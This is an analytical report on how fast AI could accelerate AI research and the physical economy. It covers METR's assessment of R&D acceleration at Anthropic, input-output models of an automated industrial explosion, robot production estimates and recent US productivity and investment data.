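Anthropic reports a fourfold uplift for its staff but much less than a doubling for the company. Both can be true because gains shrink at every step between speeding up a single task and producing the next AI model. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours of a 30-hour week coding, and AI makes her code 8 times as fast. The coding now takes 1.25 hours, but her other work still takes 20. She finishes the week's work in 21.25 hours, which makes her about 1.4 times as productive. Even if coding took no time at all, she would be only 1.5 times as productive.

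She could instead keep coding for 10 hours and produce 8 times as much code. If code and other work can replace each other to a moderate degree (an elasticity of substitution of 1), her overall output doubles (the cube root of 8 is 2).

The company's research also needs compute for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With compute fixed, doubling every researcher's productivity then multiplies total research output by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Models also improve through more training compute, which faster coding does not affect. The last row of the table assumes that this accounts for half of AI progress.

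| Gain in | If she only saves time | If she writes 8 times as much useful code |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 times | 8 times |
| One researcher's output | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| The company's research | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Overall AI progress | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, made a similar calculation from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, which gives an uplift of about 2.8 per researcher. The estimate barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If it substituted poorly, researchers would shift their time away from coding. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would have freed much of their time for other work.

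The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is similarly padded and AI helps less with the most important parts, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. His central figure is 2.5, and he adds that AI probably helps with other work too. Using Greenblatt's weights, he calculates that an uplift of 2.8 per researcher makes research 1.8 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the speed had not doubled.

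Greenblatt himself doubts the fourfold figure. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he calls it very unlikely that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. If it were, he would expect AI progress to be about 1.75 times as fast.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

All these conversions depend on guessed weights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* avoids some of the guesswork by starting from how quickly the models improved. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

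METR saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. It does not take payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, judging that its February risk report did not adequately support the conclusion that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk.

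The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). It places models and tests on a single scale, so researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores over time for the earlier period and another for the later period, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

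METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. METR's overall judgement is less precise. It thinks the pace has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Unreleased models account for some of this result, but not most of it. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still see a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

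More training compute also raises the index, but steady growth in compute cannot explain the steeper slope. If training compute triples every year, it adds about the same number of points each year, and doubling that contribution would require compute to grow ninefold a year. METR examined Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area of its work and is "confident" that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

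This rules out only one use of chips. Anthropic could still have used more of them for experiments, and running AI agents takes chips too. So the sceptics' objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities still has some weight.

METR is much less sure how much of the acceleration is due to AI. In its report, as quoted by Noahpinion, METR guesses "a majority (perhaps ≈80%)". If AI accounted for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, its help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. New training methods can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of an acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models.

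If half of Anthropic's progress comes from training compute, software research must be going about 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, as METR guesses. With Greenblatt's weights, staff would have to be about five times as productive. Faster coding alone could not make them that productive if coding is a third of the work. If METR is right, either AI already helps with much more than coding, or research depends less on chips than Greenblatt assumes.

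Anthropic's staff would say that AI helps that much. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. But by the arithmetic above, a twelvefold uplift would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast, which is within METR's margin of error. The poll figures may well be far too high, but the company's modest overall speed-up doesn't prove it.

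In the interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by making its own contributions, though METR saw signs that independent contributions will soon matter more.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold progress back and a detailed description of the data. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and promised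 a report with Anthropic's analysis.

METR names two ways it could be overstating the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press). The speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and the index might understate progress in the earlier period. The first possibility matters most for the economy, where much of the work is hard to specify or grade.

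Anthropic's statements over the year fit a gradual acceleration. In April, it judged the speedup to be "well short of" a doubling. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident in that judgement because its models were reaching the top of the tests it relied on. METR's estimate for October is higher still, but it is relative to Anthropic's past pace, whereas Anthropic's earlier statements were relative to its pace without AI.

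METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the investigation and has little confidence in this conclusion.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's contribution to grow suddenly, as it did in mathematics. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in the field. Patel argues, in passages that Noahpinion quotes, that the strengths behind this progress, great persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring subjects, also produce progress in AI research. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers and the AI can practise thousands of times, and he thinks AI research meets these conditions.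 An automated researcher that works day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much as that person in a week.

OpenAI's records from the first seven months of 2026 suggest that AI is much less advanced at research. Naam reports that, without help, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time would have taken a person about 15 minutes. On METR's standard coding tasks, Mythos Preview reached the same success rate at three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but he takes the gap as a sign that real research is much harder than the tests. Anthropic's figures similarly show that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

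Small failures add up quickly in long projects. A day of research contains about 32 quarter-hour steps. If an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes, it completes the day's work less than once in a thousand attempts. Failed attempts matter less in mathematics, because a proof checker can discard a thousand of them and keep the one that works. Parts of AI research have checks that are almost as good, such as whether a program runs faster. But the value of a new training method for the largest models may become clear only after a training run that costs millions of dollars.

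The speedrun partly tests Patel's argument because it gives fairly quick and clear feedback, which he considers decisive. Even with that feedback, the agents added little to what people had found. But the best of them found real improvements where models from the previous year had found none, and in mathematics AI went from elementary mistakes to a famous open problem in about three years. OpenAI's 15-minute limit is therefore good evidence against an automated research staff in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028.

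## Industrial accounts: how fast machines could reproduce themselves

However fast AI research becomes, physical output can grow only as fast as machines can build more machines. Researchers have estimated that speed from statistics on today's factories and equipment. By the main estimates, industry would take roughly a year to double if AI and robots could already do all the work.

### Two rough estimates

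The first of two calculations Forethought made in 2025 compares what American manufacturers own with what they produce. In 2022 they had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. If they had produced only more buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about two years, or about 1.4 years with compounding if every new factory started work immediately. The calculation leaves out the cost of labour, very roughly half of the total, but robots would probably cost less than people and could run factories day and night. AI managers might also get two to four times as much output from the same equipment. After these adjustments, Forethought estimates a doubling time of a year or less.

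The second calculation assumes humanoid robots that can do any physical job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under expert AI direction, produce twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price assumes the robot maker spreads the cost of its factory over many years. For the number of robots to double in a year, the maker would have to recover that cost in one year instead of the usual ten. Building the factory in weeks instead of a year or two would also be very expensive. Forethought therefore raises its estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to about one year, because AI would take over the design and office work that may make up half the cost of a robot.

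The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on rough corrections that change the answer by a factor of two or more. Forethought puts less weight on the second method and gives a longer doubling time at the end of its appendix, "on the order of a few years". It also notes that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. But those industries could draw workers and materials from an economy much larger than themselves, which a whole economy can't do.

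### How Forethought reached a tenfold gain

Forethought guesses that AI-directed human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. This combines a factor of 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for more workers, which multiply to 12.

For the first factor, Forethought used studies of how much output varies between people in the same job, mostly in manual jobs. A worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in a thousand, produces 1.6 times the average in one study and 1.9 times in another. Productivity varies more between firms. A firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Forethought used two standard deviations for firms instead of three because AI can improve a firm's planning quickly but can't quickly replace its old machines. For the last factor, Forethought assumed that office workers who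 lose their jobs to AI take up manual work.

One reader objected that ability may be spread much more unevenly than these studies assume, with a few workers many times better than the rest, so the gain could be larger. It could also be smaller. Productive firms are productive partly because they employ better workers, so the first two factors overlap. Doubling both the number of workers and their ability would also quadruple labour without adding machines. In the textbook growth model, that raises output only about 2.5 times, which lowers the total from 12 to about 7.5.

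### What an input-output table adds

Forethought's first estimate treats manufacturing as a single block, although factories depend on mines, power stations and builders. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, follows the whole supply chain. It uses input-output tables, the official accounts of what every industry buys from every other. They show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out.

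The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest full American input-output tables cover 2017.

Suppose an economy has 150 identical machines, robots to run them and only two industries. Each machine in a steelworks makes 8 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in a workshop uses 4 tonnes of steel to build one new machine a year. With 50 machines in the steelworks and 100 in the workshops, the economy makes 400 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for 100 new machines. If 10 old machines wear out during the year, the stock of machines grows by 90, or 60%.

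No other division of the machines gives growth as fast. With 90 in the steelworks, only 60 are left to build new machines, and with 30 there, the steel is only enough for 60 new machines. This 60% is the economy's *Von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which it can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it for any number of industries.

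Binder does this for 398 American sectors. Each one's yearly output has to cover three uses:

output = materials other sectors use up + replacement of worn-out capital + *g* × existing capital

The calculation finds the highest growth rate *g* at which all 398 sectors can expand together without shortages or surpluses. Binder assumes complete automation but no other new technology, so he adds robots and computing to each sector's purchases in proportion to the labour it now employs. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one server with eight AI chips can do the mental work of more than a hundred workers.

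| How intensively firms use their equipment | *g* if labour were free | *g* with robots and computing | *g* if these cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the survey data | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

These are continuous rates, so the doubling time is ln 2 / *g*. At 0.56 the economy doubles in 1.2 years, and at 0.79 in about ten and a half months. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots can change tools quickly but machines still have to cool down. A coarser version of the calculation for 18 rich countries gave broadly similar rates for most of them.

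Binder writes in his later summary that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in his own table, the doubling time at today's intensity of use rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Plausible estimates of the computing a human-level mind needs also span a factor of about 10,000, so the table's last column doesn't cover the worst case.

The calculation measures physical output rather than GDP. If machines made everything, including more machines, most goods would become extremely cheap, and the prices that statisticians use to calculate GDP would lose much of their meaning.

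### Why a six-week robot doesn't mean a six-week economy

A $30,000 robot that replaces workers earning $30 an hour and runs all 8,760 hours of the year does about $263,000 worth of work, so it repays its cost in six weeks. If robots needed only other robots to make them, their number might also double in six weeks.

But a robot also needs machinery, a building, steel and electricity, which all take much longer to reproduce. In the fastest-growing mix of industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction makes up 19.5%, about four times its share today, and machinery 17.1%, about sixteen times its share today. Even if robots and computing were free, the growth rate would rise only from 0.56 to 0.61.

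The six-week figure also depends on today's wages. A robot's work is worth $30 an hour only while labour is scarce. Once robots are plentiful, competition would push that price down towards the cost of making and running them. The short payback period would therefore lead investors to rush to buy the first robots, but it is a poor guide to how fast an economy full of robots would grow.

### Starting from today's economy

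The United States could not grow at the maximum rate straight away, because it produces far too many restaurant meals and office services and too little machinery. Binder notes that people consume about four fifths of output and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Even after full automation, existing machine-tool makers and builders would have to produce the first robot-run factories.

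A simple model gives an idea of how long this takes. Let *Y* be the yearly output of the existing economy, which stays constant, and let *s* be the share of it that investors put into a new, fully automated sector. That sector's capital, *K*, starts at zero and grows in two ways. It reproduces itself at the Von Neumann rate *g*, and it receives *sY* from outside every year:

yearly change in *K* = *gK* + *sY*, so after *t* years *K* = (*sY*/*g*) · (e^(*gt*) − 1)

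If it takes *v* dollars of capital to produce one dollar of output a year, the new sector produces *K*/*v*. Total output has doubled when this equals *Y*, which means that *K* has reached *vY*. Putting that into the equation and solving for time gives:

*t* = (1/*g*) · ln(1 + *g* · *v* / *s*)

Suppose *g* is 0.56, *v* is 3, and *s* is 13%, about the share of American output that now goes into private physical investment. Then *g* · *v* / *s* is about 12.9, the natural logarithm of 13.9 is 2.63, and the first doubling takes 4.7 years. If investors put in only 1% of output, the doubling takes 9.2 years, less than twice as long, because the new sector soon provides most of its own growth. If *s* stays at 13% but *g* is halved, the doubling takes 7.2 years.

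Binder also modelled the transition industry by industry, using a simplified version of the tables with 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides each year which industries to expand, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes so little of them today. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the essential sectors because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Because everything else needs energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the size of the economy.

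| Conditions after full automation | Years until utilities double | Years until they double again |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment used as intensively as today | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Round-the-clock operation | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Round-the-clock, half of output saved, six-month delays | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Both columns measure time from the start. With the more realistic assumptions in the last row, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3, because by then the economy has most of the heavy industry it needs. Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because most buildings are homes, shops and offices that people are using and that contain little a factory needs.

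In these results, the industrial explosion starts slowly even on generous assumptions. Electricity takes between two and a half and five years to double when all the work is automated on the first day and the planner makes no mistakes. A software explosion that lasted a year would be over before then.

### Ore, oil and construction time

*The AI Industrial Explosion* deducts the main physical limits, and then consumption, from the maximum growth rate one after another.

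| Included so far | Today's intensity | Round the clock, with stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier ore and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Metal supplies would do little to slow growth for the first few doublings. Copper is the bulk metal in shortest supply. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's equipment would require about as much again, some 800 million tonnes. Miners would have to use poorer ore, and each tonne of copper would take about 1.4 times as much mining equipment as today. In an economy ten times today's size, each tonne would take 3.3 times as much, and ore grades would be close to 0.1%. Below that grade, copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it takes at least a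 hundred times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron, which matters more to heavy industry, is abundant. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Oil would run short much sooner. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Natural gas would last only about one more doubling after that. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy switched to electricity from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, the round-the-clock rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.45. With nuclear power it would drop to 0.50.

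Both figures are far below the 0.70 in the table, which accounts only for a doubling of mining and fuel costs. An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would therefore grow more slowly than in the table, doubling about every year and a half, not counting construction delays. Four hours of storage is also too little for a grid that depends on solar power, as Binder conceded when a reader pointed it out. Cheaper panels and batteries would offset some of the slowdown.

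Construction time matters more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. At today's interest rates, a factory that takes two years to build costs about 10% more than one built instantly. If the economy doubles every ten months, the same steel and machines could have more than quadrupled elsewhere in that time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay between using materials and finishing the factory is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. The table uses an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If the average delay for buildings were two years, the rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.49, even if ore and energy didn't become more expensive.

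### How much people would reinvest

The largest and least certain deduction in the table is for consumption. The figures come from a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. In the model, people save far more than they do today because the returns are so high.

People might not reinvest all their output. In comments on his own report for Forethought, Davidson acknowledged that the estimate of one year per doubling assumes they will. If they continued to reinvest only a fifth, he wrote, the doublings would take five times as long. At Binder's round-the-clock rates of 0.59 and 0.79, reinvesting a fifth gives growth of about 13 to 17% a year. To reach 30%, people would have to reinvest between a third and 45% of output.

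Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. That seems to leave out the physical limits above, which could lengthen the doubling time to as much as 28 months. He expects competition to lead to a high rate of saving. Two countries of equal size might each be able to grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output. If one did and the other reinvested only half, the first would have more than twice the other's output after two years, and it could use that output to make weapons. Companies that compete for market share would be in a similar position.

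This argument is plausible for rival states but much less so for ordinary investors, who need buyers. It also weakens Binder's conclusion that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and so are making a claim about technology rather than economics. By his own figures, growth could be about 15% a year or 80% or more, depending on whether people consume or invest, and how they make that choice is an economic question.

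### Chip factories

An average over 398 sectors could hide one that can't expand quickly, and advanced chipmaking is the obvious candidate. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory estimates that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, the capacity to make the most advanced chips would grow by 17 to 18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%. He expects capable humanoid robots to add almost nothing, since chip factories are already automated apart from maintenance and repairs.

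The engineer's reasons are mostly physical. A leading chip factory takes two to four years to build. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and each takes months to assemble and set up. A silicon wafer can spend months passing through thousands of steps, and engineers have to see which chips fail before they can improve the process. Improving a leading-edge process has usually taken one to two years. Even if AI analysed every failure instantly, it would still have to wait for the next batch. The engineer calls his estimate of a 20 to 30% speed-up a guess from personal experience, and it covers only the first few years, before new factories for lithography machines could open.

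A reader raised the same worry in the comments on the first part of the series, suggesting that the yearly doubling of advanced chip production might be the main obstacle. Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that industry could offset long waiting times by building more capacity at once. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that the tables might hide the problem inside a larger sector. The reader wasn't persuaded, and answered that the outcome depends on whether a huge increase in spending can offset such a complex industry's long lead times, though the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to mass-produce.

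A small share of spending doesn't prove that an input is easy to expand. Salt is a tiny part of a baker's costs, but a bakery can't double its output of bread without more of it. How much chip production limits growth depends largely on how many workers a chip can replace. If eight chips can do the thinking of a hundred people, ten million chips could do the thinking of well over a hundred million, and slow growth in chip production would hardly matter at first. If each AI worker needed a thousand times as much computing, the supply of chips would limit the whole expansion, and Binder agrees that this could slow growth considerably. He doesn't expect the limit to last, because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

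### When some work stays human

All of these growth rates assume that machines can already do every job in the supply chain. Binder argues that a few exceptions would make little difference. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects that AI would have learned the remaining tasks by then.

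The arithmetic is right, but it gives an upper limit, because reaching it would require accountants and shop assistants to become, for example, maintenance engineers in chip factories as quickly as the machines multiply. Full automation is a less demanding condition than it sounds, though, because it covers only the tasks of heavy industry. The economy Binder describes can grow without automated doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

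He also assumes slow adoption would postpone the explosion by a few years without preventing it. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a few years matter a great deal to a forecast of the economy in 2035. A forum user who reposted the announcement of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables estimate what an automated economy could do but contain no information about when AI will be able to run a steelworks or a building site.

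### How many robots there could be by 2030

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine the early stage that the growth models skip. They suppose that humanoid robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, that money is no obstacle, and that ordinary managers, engineers and factory workers still do the building.

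Building a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although Western firms could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Most parts are plentiful, but the precision gearing that lets a small motor lift a heavy limb is not. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply of this gearing, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. They made about 16,000 in 2025. Suppliers could expand production, since the gearing needs much less precision than chips do.

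Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. They checked these estimates against wartime production. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber is less encouraging, because the United States needed four years to build that industry from almost nothing, even with massive government funding.

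Binder's transition model has about 20 million robots in use by its fourth year, which is roughly compatible with the more optimistic of these figures and well above the cautious ones. Ten million robots running around the clock would work as many hours as about 40 million people, a small fraction of the billions who do physical work. So even if a breakthrough came in 2027, people would still do most physical work in 2030. Robots that help build robots could speed up production later, but Denain and Rivière leave them out because there would be too few at first to make much difference.

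### Production methods for free labour

The growth rates above are for robots that work exactly as people do now, in the same buildings and with the same tools. Binder thinks an automated economy would grow considerably faster once it changed its methods. In the third part of his series, he considers several changes that need no new science.

Firms could do without whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. AI could bring average factories closer to the best ones. Equipment could be cheaper and wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when the economy grows slowly, but if output doubles every year, the economy will be a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out, and the machine's later output will be a negligible share of it. Firms could also use more labour and less machinery. Robots and computing would do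 a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, so buying expensive equipment to save labour would no longer be worthwhile.

For the same reason, some old methods could become attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per tonne of steel. Binder calculates that the Von Neumann rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because firms have spent seventy years replacing workers with machines. The rate rises when his model can use the best method from any of five different years to make goods that have changed little.

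His central estimate with all these changes is a rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about removing what only people need, which by itself gives a rate of 0.88 a year after accounting for construction delays. The other changes depend on much larger extrapolations, such as applying studies of small changes in wages to a fall of more than 90%.

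Delays also limit how much better methods can speed up growth. If every product took a year to reach the place where it is used, an economy that could otherwise grow at a rate of 0.8 would grow at only 0.49. Halving the capital needed to make everything would double the growth rate without delays to 1.6, but would raise the rate with them only to 0.75.

Energy sets another limit. A reader of Forethought's report pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, so a solar-powered economy can't double faster than that. This is true of present panels, which manufacturers build to last for decades. In the fourth part of his series, Binder sketches a very light solar system designed to last one year, and estimates that it could double in weeks, even counting its batteries, power lines and factories. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet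 makes on a large scale. He also thinks complex products such as chips and robots could plausibly limit growth more than energy does.

### Learning curves and living things

The doubling time stays the same if technology is fixed, but it shrinks if machines become cheaper to make, because the same effort then produces more of them. Manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience, and Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double before the cost halves. The figure is about three doublings for the economy as a whole, between one and ten for chemicals, and only a fifth of a doubling for computer chips, a well-known exception. Forethought expects between one and five for robots.

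Suppose the stock of machines takes a year to double at first, and the speed doubles after every three doublings. The first nine doublings, which make the stock about 500 times as large, then take just over five years, compared with nine at a constant speed. They would take about two years if the speed doubled after every doubling, and seven if it doubled after every five.

Forethought extended this to the largest number of robots that the Earth could support. If robots were as energy-efficient as people and used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, there could be about a hundred trillion, a billion times as many as manufacturers had produced by 2025. By then, the doubling time would be a few hours with average learning and less than a second with the fastest learning in the range. The latter is absurd and shows that the curve can't continue that far. Davidson agreed in the comments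 that learning curves probably flatten as a technology approaches its limits. Every important kind of equipment, not only robots, would also have to become cheaper. Forethought's list omits construction, the largest sector in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

Forethought looked to biology for a more believable limit. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. The researcher Carl Shulman had already used such comparisons in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He thought that doubling every few months might be a conservative estimate for the machine economy, because some complex living things copy themselves in days.

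Forethought first described days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of robot doublings. When a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, Davidson accepted that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Engineers might do better than evolution, or they might do worse, because machines that can make everything in a modern economy, including power stations, may need to be much more complicated than a fruit fly.

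Biology shows that no law of physics prevents a machine with a simple brain from copying itself within days, but it offers little guidance on how long a whole economy would take to copy itself. A rat grows quickly because it eats food that plants have already made from air, water and sunlight. Similarly, a robot pays for itself in six weeks only if steelworks and power stations already exist to supply it.

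## Current economic data: what is visible so far

The competing models imply different patterns in today's statistics. If a software explosion comes first, AI's capabilities and AI companies' revenue should rise very fast while GDP hardly changes. If an industrial explosion is coming, investment in machines, power stations and robots should rise before output does. If AI spreads slowly, productivity should rise a little each year for a long time. The most detailed figures are from the United States.

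### Output and productivity

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1% over the three months. A single quarter means little because growth varies widely between quarters. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth.

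Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better place to look for AI's effect. According to official figures in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and by 2.1% over the whole year. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Growth has picked up, but the latest year was no faster than the average for a period that began almost three years before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, likewise judge that AI's effect on total productivity is still small, though they expect it to become large.

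If AI were already raising productivity, the effect should be larger in information, finance and professional services than in construction and hotels, where AI can do less of the work. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve study, finds that productivity grows faster in the industries more exposed to AI, but the trend in each group has stayed much the same over time.

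The *labour share*, the part of income that goes to workers, fell to 53.0% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. Growth models predict such a fall when machines replace people, but the share was already falling long before ChatGPT, so the new low is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

British companies surveyed by the Bank of England estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% in three years, according to *Ngân hàng Trung ương Anh dội "gáo nước lạnh"* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese business site CafeF. That is between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year. The firms that develop and install AI have a more visible effect, and may account for nearly a fifth of Britain's GDP growth in 2026.

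### Data centres instead of factories

Investment has changed far more than productivity. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
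| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The percentages are approximate, because these firms also spend abroad and build things other than data centres. By these figures, AI is still one of the largest investment booms on record. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. American railway investment peaked at 2.6% of GDP in 1854, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*.

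Even so, the boom has added little to American output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated its effect with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre buildings has reached about 2.5% of GDP, 1.3 percentage points above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that imports make up three quarters of this extra investment. When a company buys a foreign server, statisticians add the price to investment and subtract it again as an import, so the purchase doesn't change GDP. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP, which is also Furman's estimate of how much the building boom has raised output. Rising share prices have also encouraged people to spend more, and together the two effects have raised output by about 0.6%.

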